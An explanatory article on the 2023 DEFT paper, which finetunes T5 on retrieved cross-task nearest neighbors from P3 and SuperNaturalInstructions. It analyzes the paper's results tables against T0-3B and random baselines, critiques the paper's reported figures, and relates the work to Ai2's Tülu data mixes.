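# Data-efficient finetuning with cross-task nearest neighbors: the 2023 paper by Pradeep Dasigi and colleagues

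## The problem the paper set out to solve

*Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors* (2023), by Hamish Ivison, Noah A. Smith, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Pradeep Dasigi, presents a way to train a language model for a particular task when nobody has written correct answers for that task. The method uses a small set of unanswered examples to search a very large collection of answered examples from other tasks, then trains the model on only the closest matches. The main claim is that a model trained this way usually does better on its task than one trained on the whole collection, while using only a few percent of the data.

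The four authors posted the paper in December 2022, revised it in May 2023 and published it that July in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a companion volume to the proceedings of the association's 2023 conference in Toronto. They called the method DEFT, for Data-Efficient FineTuning. All four worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and Smith and Hajishirzi were also professors at the University of Washington.

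Dasigi is the last author, which in this field usually means the senior researcher on a project. He had also helped make two of the datasets the paper tests its models on. For Qasper, where he was first author, people who had seen only a research paper's title and abstract wrote questions about it. DROP's questions about short passages require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Underline's *Pradeep Dasigi*, a conference speaker's profile, describes him as a senior research scientist at Ai2 who works on OLMo, the institute's open language model, and on choosing training data efficiently. LLMpeople's *Pradeep Dasigi*, an entry in a directory of language-model researchers, still listed him at Ai2 in March 2026. That same month Hajishirzi was moving to Microsoft while keeping her university post, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. GeekWire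 later reported that Smith stayed at Ai2.

### Labels, prompts and zero-shot tests

A language model is first pretrained to predict missing or following words in a very large amount of text. Finetuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, usually to make it good at a particular task. In both stages, the model produces an output, and a program measures how far that output is from the desired one and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce the difference. The stages differ mainly in their data, which is what this paper is about.

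A labeled example contains an input and its correct output, while an unlabeled example contains only the input. Labeled examples can cost far more to obtain. A law firm may own thousands of court opinions, and pulling out a few hundred of them costs next to nothing. But to label them for a task such as choosing which of five statements gives the holding of the cited case, someone who knows the law has to read each one and work out the answer. Choosing the correct holding is the task in CaseHOLD, one of the paper's test datasets.

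Prompts make it possible to borrow labels from other datasets. Datasets in language research traditionally came as bare fields, such as two sentences and a number from 0 to 2 recording whether the first implies the second, with no explanation of what the number means. A prompt, as the paper uses the term, is a template that turns such a record into ordinary text, for instance: "Suppose the museum closes at five on Sundays. Can we infer that it is open on Sunday evening? Yes, no or maybe?" The correct output is then the word "No". Once every dataset has text as both input and output, a single model can train on hundreds of them at once, and a new task needs only a new description. Researchers often write several prompts for one dataset, so the same record can appear in training many times in different words.

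Training a model on many prompted tasks raises the question of how well it can do a task it was not trained on. In a zero-shot test, the model receives a prompt for the new task but no labeled examples. A few-shot test allows a small number of labeled examples, often a few dozen. Some researchers put these examples in the prompt, while others finetune the model on them. Finetuning matters for DEFT because Ivison and colleagues also tried their models as starting points for finetuning on a few labeled examples from the target task.

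### The models and the pools

The paper builds on T5, a family of models that Google researchers introduced in 2019. In T5, an encoder converts the input text into lists of numbers, called representations, and a decoder generates the output from them. The largest T5 has about 11 billion parameters, but the paper mainly uses a version with about 3 billion. T5 and its descendants are now far behind current models, but in 2022 they were a standard choice for academic work because anyone could download and retrain them.

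T0-3B is one of those descendants. BigScience, a large open research collaboration, released the T0 models in 2021. It made them by finetuning T5 on a broad sample of the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, a collection of existing datasets for which its members had written prompts. They kept whole kinds of task out of the training data to use for zero-shot tests, including the sentence-implication task in the museum example. T0-3B did well enough on these tests to become a common point of comparison, and it is the main one in the DEFT paper. The comparison is fairly clean because T0-3B and the largest DEFT models have the same size and T5 ancestry and differ mostly in their finetuning data.

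P3 is also the larger of the two pools that Ivison and colleagues searched. It holds about 100 million examples, counting one record under two prompts as two examples. The other pool comes from SuperNaturalInstructions, a collection in which each task carries a written definition of what the model should do, much like instructions to a human annotator. It has 75,317 examples, less than a thousandth as many as P3. This difference is useful for judging the method, because discarding most of a pool is harder to justify when it has only 75,000 examples than when it has 100 million.

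### One model for everything

The usual practice in 2021 and 2022 was to train one model on as much prompted multitask data as possible, as with T0 and Google's FLAN. *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors* puts T0's training set at roughly 11 million examples, counting prompt variations separately. The developers chose the training datasets without using any information about the tasks they would later test on.

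Developers had good reasons to work this way. They wanted a model that could follow instructions they had not foreseen, and if they picked training data with the test in mind, the test would be weak evidence of that ability. A single model is convenient because one expensive training run serves every later user. FLAN's developers had also found that scores on unseen tasks rose as they added more kinds of task to the training data.

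But someone with a single task only needs a model that does well on that task, called the target task. Ivison and colleagues had two reasons to doubt that all those millions of examples help with it.

One problem was negative interference, a loss of performance on one task caused by training on data for others. Because all the tasks in a multitask model share the same parameters, an update that improves its summaries of news articles may make it slightly worse at picking the correct legal holding. These conflicts may be small or cancel out when there are only a few tasks, but with hundreds of tasks and datasets of very different sizes, the model can end up worse at some tasks than if it had been trained on fewer. Dasigi and colleagues cited earlier multitask experiments by Vamsi Aribandi and colleagues in which this had happened.

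The other reason was that relevant data was already known to help. In 2020, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues had shown that a pretrained model does better on a task after extra pretraining on text from the same domain, such as biomedical papers for a biomedical task. If relevance matters for unlabeled text, it probably matters for labeled examples too.

These two reasons are easy to confuse, but they have slightly different implications. If interference is the main problem, irrelevant examples actively harm the model, and removing them improves it. If relevance matters most, irrelevant examples may do no harm beyond using up training time that better examples could have filled. A model trained on a well-chosen subset could beat T0-3B in either case, so that result would be consistent with negative interference but would not establish it. The paper treats interference as a hypothesis that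 motivates the method.

### The hypothesis and its price

The common practice is to finetune one model on a broad sample of the pool and use it for every task. DEFT instead uses unlabeled examples of the target task, called query examples, to pick a subset of the pool, then finetunes a model for that task on the subset alone. Ivison and colleagues expected this model to do at least as well on the target task as the general one, even though the subset is a small fraction of the pool.

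"At least as well" could mean a tie or a clear win. A tie would be useful because it would mean that most of the pool is redundant for any given task and that training could be much cheaper. A clear win would be a stronger result, since it would mean the usual practice had been reducing accuracy as well as wasting money.

Selecting individual examples for the subset S was also a departure from earlier work on transfer between tasks, which mostly tried to identify helpful datasets and then trained on everything in them. Ivison and colleagues thought that too coarse, because a dataset may contain some examples that resemble the target task and many that don't. A person couldn't select the examples by hand, because P3 is so large and it is often not obvious which source tasks will help with a given target. They therefore selected examples automatically, by measuring the similarity between representations.

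The approach depends on the user having some unlabeled examples of the target task. The December 2022 abstract gave the number as 250 to 1,000, and the revised version lowered the minimum to 32. That requirement is much easier to meet, since a user can produce 32 inputs for most tasks in an afternoon, while 250 might be hard to get for a rare or confidential task.

The authors did not call their setting true zero-shot, because even 32 examples are more than T0 received. Training uses no target-task labels, as in a zero-shot test, but the query examples show the inputs' length, likely topics and question format, and this information shapes the training set. T0-3B was tested on the same questions without such preparation. When DEFT models do better, the comparison therefore partly measures the value of knowing the target task in advance.

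That would make the comparison unfair as a test of following unforeseen instructions, but it seems reasonable as practical advice for someone who has a task and a folder of unlabeled inputs, because that person has the extra information and would be foolish not to use it. The drawback is that each new task requires another search and another round of finetuning, and produces a separate model. Someone with fifty tasks may prefer T0-3B even if it is somewhat worse at each.

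### The nearest earlier method

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) had already used unlabeled examples to search a pool of training data in *Unsupervised Cross-Task Generalization via Retrieval Augmentation*. Their method, ReCross, was designed for much the same situation. It uses a few unlabeled examples of the target task as queries to retrieve a small part of the multitask training data. ReCross first does a fast comparison of representations across the whole collection, then a slower reranking in which a second model scores the query and each candidate as a pair. It then updates the main model on the retrieved examples.

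The two methods differ in which model they update. ReCross starts with a model that has already had general multitask training, then gives it a second, more focused round of training on the retrieved examples. According to Ivison and colleagues, Lin and colleagues also held that good retrieval required a multitask-trained model, because the representations of an ordinary pretrained model would not group useful neighbors together.

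DEFT skips the first round. It starts with a T5 model that has had no multitask finetuning and trains it only on the retrieved examples. This makes it possible to compare training on the retrieved subset directly with training on the broad sample. When ReCross improves a model, the improvement comes on top of what the model learned from the broad mixture, so the result doesn't show whether the mixture was needed. Any interference from the mixture is also already in the parameters, and a short second round may not undo it.

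It also meant giving up the kind of model ReCross had used for its search. If Lin and colleagues were right about retrieval, plain T5 representations would return poor neighbors, and a model trained only on those neighbors would have no broad training to make up for them.

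## How the training data is found and used

DEFT searches the pool by comparing representations, so it must first compute one for every example. P3 contains about 100 million examples.

Ivison and colleagues run the text of each example through T5's encoder, which outputs a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). In the 3-billion-parameter T5, each list has 2,048 numbers. They then average the lists position by position. If an example has L tokens and the encoder's outputs for them are h_1 to h_L, its representation is

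(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_L) / L

A ten-word question and a long legal passage have representations of the same size, so a program can measure the distance between them. The method weights every token equally, whereas RDS+, a later method from *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), gives more weight to tokens near the end.

At ordinary precision, 100 million of these lists would take up about 800 gigabytes, and comparing a query with each of them would be slow. Ivison and colleagues therefore build a compressed index with FAISS, an open-source search library. The index splits each list into short segments and replaces each segment with the code number of the closest entry in a small codebook. It also links each example to some of its neighbors, and a search follows those links toward the query instead of checking the whole pool. The search sometimes misses an example that an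 exhaustive comparison would find. Building the index takes a lot of work, but the index doesn't depend on the target task, so it can be reused for any number of tasks.

The remaining steps are specific to the target:

1. Put each query example into prompt form and encode it in the same way as the pool.
2. For each query example, take the k pool examples whose representations lie closest to it. The main experiments use k = 500.
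3. Merge the results into one set, R, keeping a single copy of any example that came up more than once.
4. Finetune a fresh copy of T5 on R and its labels for 5 epochs (complete passes through the data), with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00005. The batch size is the number of examples behind each update to the parameters, and the learning rate controls how large the updates are.

Merging discards the number of queries each pool example is close to, so an example close to 300 queries is treated the same in R as one close to a single query.

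Lin and colleagues average encoder outputs in the same way for ReCross, but they retrieve only 512 examples and make two passes over them with a learning rate of 0.000001, a fiftieth of DEFT's. They use these settings to avoid overfitting a model that already has multitask training. DEFT starts from a model without that training, so it needs far more data and larger updates.

### How large the training set is

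Suppose a law firm supplies 1,000 unlabeled passages for CaseHOLD. The search retrieves 500 neighbors for each passage, or 500,000 results in total. Many are duplicates, since passages from similar cases have similar neighbors. Ivison and colleagues report a 5- to 50-fold overlap, which would leave 10,000 to 100,000 different examples. At 5 epochs and 8 examples per update, training would take 6,250 to 62,500 updates.

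Dasigi and colleagues also report that the retrieved sets amount to 0.1 to 2% of P3, or 100,000 to 2 million examples if the pool holds 100 million. The upper figure is four times the most the search could return, even with no neighbors shared between queries. The smaller models in the paper used 2,500 neighbors per query, which accounts for part of the difference. The table assumes 1,000 queries and the same range of overlap in both cases.

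| Neighbors per query | Results before merging | Examples after merging | Share of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 2,500,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 0.5% |

Even the larger setting reaches only a quarter of the reported maximum, and the paper's figures are not fully consistent. Anyone using the method can expect a training set of tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. That is a small part of P3 on either calculation, though the exact percentage matters for quoting the reduction in data.

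### Testing the choices

Searching with plain T5 was the riskiest choice, because Lin and colleagues had some evidence that a multitask-trained encoder works better. Retrieval with that encoder gave an average score of 43.6 on their ten target tasks, before any reranking. Retrieval with SentenceBERT, a model trained to recognize sentences with similar meanings, gave 40.2. Picking examples at random gave 39.1, and the model with no further training scored 40.4, so SentenceBERT's neighbors did not help on average. Lin and colleagues concluded that similar meaning is a poor guide to which examples will help, and that the search should look for examples that require similar skills.

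Unlike SentenceBERT, plain T5 hasn't been trained to give similar representations to sentences with similar meanings, and its representations may retain more about the format of a question or the kind of answer it calls for. Ivison and colleagues compared T5 with BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Models trained on BM25's results averaged 45.7 across the paper's 14 test datasets, against 51.3 for models trained on T5's. This 5.6-point gap is good evidence that T5's representations capture something useful beyond shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether a multitask-trained encoder would do better still.

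The encoder can also be much smaller than the model trained on the retrieved examples, which saves compute because the encoder has to process the entire pool. When Ivison and colleagues built the index with T5-base, which has about 250 million parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the retrieved examples averaged 50.8, compared with 51.3 when a model of its own size made the index.

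T5-base averaged 39.8 with its own index. The paper reports an average of 42.8 with the large model's index, which would make the effect larger for a small trained model, but the 14 individual scores behind that figure average 40.9. If those scores are right, T5-base scores about one point lower with its own index, not three, and there is little reason to think that small models need a better search than large ones do.

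Another test removed the task instructions from the text used in the search. In SuperNaturalInstructions, the task definition is often longer than the example, so an average over all tokens might mostly reflect the definition. Removing the instructions changed the average score on that collection's test tasks by only 0.3 points (49.5 against 49.2). Searching with the inputs alone seems to find useful neighbors about as well. Lin and colleagues had found that disturbing the instructions made ReCross much worse, but ReCross updates a model that has already learned to rely on instructions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

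Raising the number of neighbors or the number of queries helps at first, but then the gains level off or the scores fall. ReCross shows a similar pattern at a smaller scale. Its average rose from 40.8 to 44.5 when the number of retrieved examples went from 256 to 512, then fell slightly to 44.0 at 1,024. Its score also rose as the number of queries went from 1 to 16, then dropped by two points at 32.

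Negative interference from more distant neighbors would produce such a decline. But with the number of epochs fixed, a larger R also means more updates, so runs with more neighbors differ in training length as well as data. A user without labels can't measure accuracy to tell when additional neighbors have started to hurt, and so has to rely on a default such as 500.

### When a few labels are available

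When a user can label a few dozen examples, Ivison and colleagues finetune the DEFT model a second time on them. Adjusting 3 billion parameters to fit so little data could easily make the model memorize it, so they use IA3 for this round, which trains a small number of new parameters and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced IA3, which strengthens some signals inside the model and weakens others. T5, like other transformers, is a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of numbers. These queries are unrelated to DEFT's query examples. The model compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to determine how much weight to give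 each of them, then adds up their values in those proportions. The feed-forward step expands each token's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks it again.

IA3 adds one scaling vector for the keys, one for the values, and one for the middle of the feed-forward step. With Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values, d_k for the length of a key, and ⊙ for multiplying two lists entry by entry, the attention step becomes

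softmax( Q (l_k ⊙ Kᵀ) / √d_k ) (l_v ⊙ V)

The softmax turns the comparison scores into proportions that add up to 1. The feed-forward step becomes

(l_ff ⊙ γ(W_1 x)) W_2

where x is the input, W_1 and W_2 are the model's existing weight matrices, and γ is the nonlinear function. Training changes only l_k, l_v and l_ff. All their entries start at 1, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. If an entry of l_v rises to 1.2, that component of every value becomes 20% stronger, and an entry of 0 would switch the component off. Layers in T5's decoder get a second pair of key and value vectors, because they have a second attention step that reads the encoder's output.

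IA3 trains about 0.02% of the parameters of T0-3B, or roughly 600,000, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient finetuning. When Liu and colleagues finetuned T0-3B on 20 to 70 labeled examples per task, IA3 reached a median accuracy of 64.6%, against 63.3% for updating the whole model. None of the nine other parameter-efficient methods they tried beat full finetuning. DEFT uses their training settings of 1,000 updates, a batch size of 8, and a peak learning rate of 0.003. Their evidence comes from a model with broad multitask training, though, and a DEFT model has seen a much narrower set of examples.

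IA3 also let Liu and colleagues keep one shared T0 and store only a few megabytes of scaling vectors for each task. DEFT's users lose most of this storage saving because its first round changes all of T5's parameters.

### What the search returned

For any given target, most of P3's source datasets contribute nothing to R, and the search never takes more than 27% of any one dataset. This pattern fits the decision to select individual examples instead of whole datasets, but the support is weaker than it may appear, because the limit on the number of neighbors would have prevented the search from taking all of a very large dataset anyway. The pattern also doesn't show that the selected examples are better than the rest. Testing that would require training on a random 27% of the same dataset and comparing the results.

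The paper's appendix shows sample queries with some of their neighbors. Many of the neighbors are product reviews with no visible connection to the query. They appear even for WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and for StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. It is hard to see how product reviews would help a model learn either task.

Reviews make up a much smaller share of the training data than someone reading only those samples might conclude. In the paper's breakdown by source, Amazon reviews supply at most 8% of the data retrieved for any target. For WiC, StoryCloze, WinoGrande and WSC (the last two test what a pronoun or a blank refers to), their share is rounded to 0.00, so it is less than half a percent. Ten examples drawn at random from such a set would include a review less than 5% of the time, yet the samples for all four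 targets include reviews.

The paper does not explain this. Merging could account for some of it. If the same few hundred reviews were close to nearly every query, they would appear in almost any sample of neighbors but only once each in R. They would then be a tiny part of the training data and do little harm. They would still suggest a problem with the search, because if an example is close to every query, its closeness is little evidence that it is relevant to a particular task.

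Some odd-looking neighbors may also be useful. Lin and colleagues found that ReCross did better on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, after they removed the multiple-choice datasets from its pool, though most people would have guessed the opposite. A person's sense of which examples look relevant is therefore an unreliable test of usefulness, and training on R with and without the reviews would be a better one.

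## Whether it beat training on everything

Ivison and colleagues tested DEFT on 14 datasets. Eleven came from the zero-shot tests that T0's developers had used, counting each of ANLI's three rounds as a dataset. The others were CaseHOLD, DROP and QasperEvidence, which involves finding the evidence for an answer in a research paper. For each dataset, they searched P3 for neighbors, trained a separate 3-billion-parameter T5 on them, and scored it on the dataset's test questions. Training used no labels from the target dataset.

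They compared these models with T0-3B and with T5 models trained on as many random P3 examples as DEFT used. Plain random selection gives every example in the pool the same chance, so the largest source datasets dominate the sample. Balanced random selection takes an equal share from each source dataset. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and, for most datasets, are the percentage of correct answers.

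| Dataset | Task | DEFT | T0-3B | Balanced random | Plain random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD | Holding of a cited case | 37.2 | 30.9 | 38.7 | 19.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a passage | 31.0 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 24.3 |
| QasperEvidence | Evidence in research papers | 28.5 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| RTE | Sentence implication | 74.0 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| ANLI round 1 | Sentence implication | 39.8 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
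| ANLI round 2 | Sentence implication | 37.5 | 32.6 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| ANLI round 3 | Sentence implication | 41.4 | 35.3 | 41.7 | 38.0 |
| CB | Sentence implication | 60.7 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 60.7 |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest continuation of a text | 33.1 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 27.4 |
| StoryCloze | Right ending to a story | 95.3 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande | What a blank refers to | 50.6 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
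| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 39.4 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 47.1 |
| COPA | Likelier cause or effect | 95.0 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| WiC | Same word, same meaning | 54.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 | 51.4 |
| Average | | 51.3 | 46.5 | 50.4 | 45.9 |

DEFT beat T0-3B on every dataset except WSC, and by 4.8 points on average. Some gains were large. The error rate fell from about 25% to 5% on COPA and from 13.5% to 4.7% on StoryCloze.

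The two pronoun-style datasets are less informative. On WinoGrande, which offers two choices, every model in the table scored about as well as guessing. On WSC, always giving the more common answer would score 63.5, well above all four models, so DEFT's loss of more than ten points there was to a model that couldn't do the task either.

### The 3 to 30% claim

The abstract of *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors* puts the gains at 3 to 30% on 12 of the 14 datasets. These are relative gains, the increase divided by the comparison model's score. COPA's rise from 74 to 95 is 21 points, or 28%. The same increase in points is a larger relative gain when the comparison model's score is lower. An improvement of almost nine points was a 10% gain on StoryCloze but a 43% gain on QasperEvidence.

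The 43% relative gain on QasperEvidence, from 19.9 to 28.5, lies outside the stated range of 3 to 30%. The next largest gain is COPA's 28%, so the range is accurate for eleven of the twelve datasets it is meant to cover. The other two datasets are WSC, where DEFT did worse, and WinoGrande, where it gained about 1%. The median relative gain over all 14 is 13%, which agrees with the individual scores and summarizes them better than either end of the range.

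The smallest gain, 3%, is on CB, whose test set has only 56 questions. The scores of 58.9 and 60.7 correspond to 33 and 34 correct answers, a difference of one question.

The abstract also describes the competing models as trained on "all available data", which is too strong for T0-3B. As a footnote in the paper acknowledges, its training covered about 10% of the pool. Beating T0-3B therefore doesn't show that a small selection beats the whole of P3. The saving is also smaller than it sounds. If DEFT uses 2% of the pool, it needs a fifth as much data as T0-3B, not a fiftieth. (For the smaller retrieved sets, the saving over T0-3B is much larger.)

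### What a balanced random sample can do

T0-3B and the DEFT models were trained by different people, with different settings, on different amounts of data chosen by different methods. Any of these differences could contribute to the 4.8-point gap. The models trained on randomly chosen data are a better test of the search because Ivison and colleagues trained them too, from the same T5 and on the same amount of data.

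Cutting the data to DEFT's size by random selection lowered the average only slightly, to 45.9, which is 0.6 points below T0-3B. Taking equal shares from each source dataset raised the average by 4.5 points, to 50.4, and retrieval added another 0.9.

Balanced random selection recovers 3.9 of the 4.8 points that separate DEFT from T0-3B, or about four fifths. It doesn't need an index of 100 million examples, a search, or any examples of the target task. A developer could also train a single model on one balanced sample, use it for every task, and still get most of the improvement.

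DEFT beat balanced random selection on 8 of the 14 datasets and lost on 6. Fourteen coin flips would give at least eight heads about 40% of the time, so this count is no evidence of a general advantage. DEFT beat T0-3B on 13 of the 14, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good, even allowing for some overlap between the three rounds of ANLI.

On CaseHOLD, DEFT scored 37.2, above T0-3B's 30.9 but below the 38.7 of the balanced random model, which used no search. Comparing DEFT only with T0-3B could therefore make the search seem more useful than it was. The plain random model scored 19.0, about what guessing among five holdings would give, so the important factor here was enough variety in the training data. On StoryCloze, the balanced model scored 94.1, and DEFT scored only 1.2 points higher.

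This weakens the case for both ideas behind the method. If relevance mattered most, models trained on a sample spread evenly over dozens of mostly unrelated datasets should have done much worse than models trained on data chosen to resemble the target. They did slightly worse on average and better on six datasets. Strong negative interference should have hurt these balanced models as well, since they trained on plenty of data for other tasks.

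Interference might still explain why plain random selection did so badly, but so might a shortage of useful examples, and the averages are consistent with either explanation. One test would be to add unrelated examples to DEFT's retrieved set while keeping the number of passes over the original examples the same. If accuracy fell, the added examples would be doing harm.

The random models do show that most of P3 is redundant for these tests, at least for a T5 of this size. That finding is useful and is half of what Ivison and colleagues set out to show, but it doesn't depend on nearest neighbors.

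### Where retrieval still helped

On four datasets, retrieval does seem to have found useful training data that a balanced sample lacks. The clearest case is DROP, where the balanced model scored 27.6, almost the same as T0-3B's 27.4, and DEFT scored 31.0, so nearly all of the improvement came from retrieval. Retrieval also accounted for 3.8 of the 4.9 points gained over T0-3B on HellaSwag and 5.3 of the 8.6 gained on QasperEvidence. On COPA, DEFT beat the balanced model by seven points.

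DROP requires arithmetic over a passage, and QasperEvidence requires finding evidence in a scientific paper. Most datasets in a general pool don't involve either skill, so an equal share from each dataset would contain few relevant examples, while a search can collect more. This explanation seems plausible, but retrieval did not help on CaseHOLD, which is also a specialized task, and on RTE, DEFT scored four points below both random models. It would be hard to predict whether retrieval would help on a new task.

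### How much the margins can bear

Some of these differences come from tests with very few questions. For a test with n questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is how far the score would typically be from the true accuracy because of which questions happened to be in the test. The standard error is about 6.5 points for CB, which has 56 questions, 4.9 points for WSC, which has 104, and 3 points for COPA, which has 100, at an accuracy of 88%.

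DEFT beat balanced random selection by three questions on CB and seven on COPA, and trailed it by seven on WSC. None of these gaps reaches two standard errors of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. The gains on HellaSwag and DROP are much more reliable, because those datasets have thousands of test questions and a gap of three or four points is far larger than the sampling error.

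A plain average gives all 14 datasets the same weight, so one COPA question affects it about as much as a hundred HellaSwag questions. Without CB, COPA and WSC, which have tiny test sets, DEFT averages 47.6, T0-3B 42.5 and balanced random selection 46.9. DEFT's lead over T0-3B is then 5.1 points, slightly more than before, so it doesn't come from those three datasets. Its lead over balanced random selection shrinks from 0.9 to 0.6 points.

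Two training runs of the same method may also differ by several points on the smaller datasets, because they can draw different random examples or see them in a different order. Ivison and colleagues point to high variance on WSC and RTE, the two datasets where DEFT did worst against balanced random selection, so chance may explain some of those losses. It may equally explain some of DEFT's wins on small datasets.

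The paper's significance tests are hard to use because a table caption gives the threshold as p < 0.5. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept differences that chance produces up to half the time. The usual threshold is 0.05, so a missing zero is the most likely explanation, but a reader can't confirm that from the caption.

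### The smaller pool

The SuperNaturalInstructions experiments compare training on retrieved examples with training on everything. For each model, Ivison and colleagues retrieved about 3,500 examples, less than 5% of the pool of 75,317, and tested on 12 held-out tasks. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the expected answer's wording appears in the model's output in the same order.

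DEFT averaged 49.2, which was 1.5 points lower than a model trained on the full pool (50.7) but higher than models trained on the same number of random examples (45.7). The abstract calls the results comparable, which is fair for a method that discards 95% of the data, but they don't support the idea that the discarded examples do harm. Training on a pool this small also takes little compute, so most users would have little reason to accept a lower score.

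On SuperNaturalInstructions, retrieval beat random selection by 3.5 points, about four times its lead over the balanced sample from P3. That dataset has about 100 training examples for each source task, so a random sample from it is already close to balanced. On the face of it, this is much better evidence for retrieval than the P3 results.

But most of the lead comes from one task. On textual entailment (sentence implication), DEFT scored about 50 and random selection about 13. If the 12 tasks count equally, that 37-point gap accounts for 3.1 points of the average lead. The other 11 tasks contribute the remaining 0.4, so DEFT's average lead on those tasks was less than half a point.

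A score of 13 is also strangely low. Entailment questions usually have two or three permitted answers, so picking one at random should score at least 33. The random models probably often failed to write any of the permitted answers, and ROUGE-L gives little or no credit for a correct judgment in the wrong words. Retrieval may have fixed this by supplying examples with the right kind of answer. That would help a user, but it is a much narrower benefit than better reasoning about sentences. A developer could perhaps get it more easily by restricting the model's output to the permitted answers. The P3 results fit this explanation, since the random models beat DEFT on RTE, another entailment dataset.

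### When some labels are available

Ivison and colleagues then used IA3 to finetune each model on 20 to 70 labeled examples of the target task, for each of the eleven datasets from T0's zero-shot tests. DEFT averaged 64.1, balanced random selection 63.6 and T0-3B 60.1.

*Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors* describes the DEFT models as a better starting point than T0-3B for this kind of training, with relative gains of 2 to 23% on eight datasets (counting ANLI as one). The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where the score rose from 34.7 to 42.5.

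Before the models were given any labels, their averages on these same eleven datasets were 56.5 for DEFT, 52.0 for T0-3B and 56.0 for balanced random selection. The labels added about eight points to each, so the order and the gaps stayed nearly the same. DEFT led balanced random selection by half a point both before and after. The DEFT models kept their lead, but there is little sign that they learn more from a given set of labels.

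Ivison and colleagues also ran this experiment with only the 20 to 70 few-shot examples as queries, instead of 1,000 unlabeled ones, and the average was again 64.1. This is convenient, because a user can search with the same few examples they label. It is less convincing as evidence that a small number of queries finds the right neighbors, because a balanced random sample, which uses no queries, comes within half a point. So the average on these datasets isn't very sensitive to which examples the model trains on.

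### Paying for labels instead

Someone who can afford annotators might do better to label examples of the target task instead of using retrieval. Ivison and colleagues examined this choice on QasperEvidence, where even unlabeled examples cost money because a person has to write the questions. They assumed that a labeled example costs 3.25 times as much as an unlabeled one, so 1,000 unlabeled examples cost as much as about 308 labeled ones.

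Dasigi and colleagues found that DEFT was a better use of the budget than labeling data for the target task if the money would buy fewer than about 1,000 labels. With a larger budget, labeling worked better. They give the limit as 3,000 labels in the paper's conclusion, but that conflicts with their analysis, and the lower figure is safer to plan with.

Even 1,000 may be too high for other tasks. DEFT had its largest relative gain over T0-3B on QasperEvidence, so testing on it favors DEFT. On a task like CaseHOLD, where the search added nothing to a balanced sample, labeling would probably become the better choice sooner. A higher price ratio would have the opposite effect. The law firm's unlabeled passages are nearly free, so its ratio would be far above 3.25, and the same budget would buy very few labels.

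## From one task to a general data mix

DEFT produces a separate model for each task. The developers of a chat model usually want one model that can solve math problems, write code and answer questions in several languages, so they have to choose a data mix, meaning which source datasets to use and how much to take from each. Ai2 faced this choice with Tülu, its family of open chat models, which all four DEFT authors worked on.

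### How Ai2 made the Tülu mixes

The first Tülu paper, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, came out in June 2023, a month before the DEFT paper appeared in *Findings*, and doesn't cite DEFT. Wang, Ivison and colleagues finetuned a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on each of 12 datasets separately and gave every resulting model the same six tests.

No dataset gave the best results on every test. Training on a collection of step-by-step solutions raised a model's score on grade-school math problems from 14.5 to 40.0, but GPT-4 rated its answers above those of an older OpenAI model only 6% of the time. With ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, that figure was 70.5%, but the score on multilingual questions fell from 43.2 to 30.5.

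This is more direct evidence of negative interference than anything in the DEFT paper, because Wang and colleagues compared each finetuned model with the same model before finetuning. In one of the worst cases, finetuning on SuperNaturalInstructions, the smaller of DEFT's two pools, cut the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 39.3 to 4.5. The answers in that dataset are short, so the model may have learned to skip reasoning steps more than it lost the ability to produce them.

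Wang and colleagues then joined seven of the datasets and left more careful mixing to future work. The mix had the highest average score, 45.2, compared with 42.0 for ShareGPT, the best single dataset. But it was best on only two of the six tests, so a user with one target task would often have done better with a single well-chosen dataset.

In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues again made a mix by hand, this time for Tülu 2, and again did not cite DEFT. They dropped a dataset that had done poorly in earlier experiments, sampled from the largest collections, and added new sources, including 140 examples they wrote to teach the model its name. The new mix had 326,154 examples, down from 490,445. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 47.8 to 54.2, although the multilingual score fell by more than six points. At 70 billion parameters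 the average rose only from 71.5 to 72.4, so the choice of mix may matter less for stronger models.

The process for the third version was more like DEFT. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), by Nathan Lambert and colleagues, the developers first built a separate mix for each skill, ignoring the others, to estimate how good the model could get at that skill. They then combined these mixes, added and removed datasets to improve the skills that lagged, and cut down the largest sources. But they chose datasets by repeated trials, whereas DEFT chooses individual examples by similarity. The three Tülu papers share four authors with DEFT, though that alone is not evidence that DEFT influenced the mixes.

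### A search for several tasks at once

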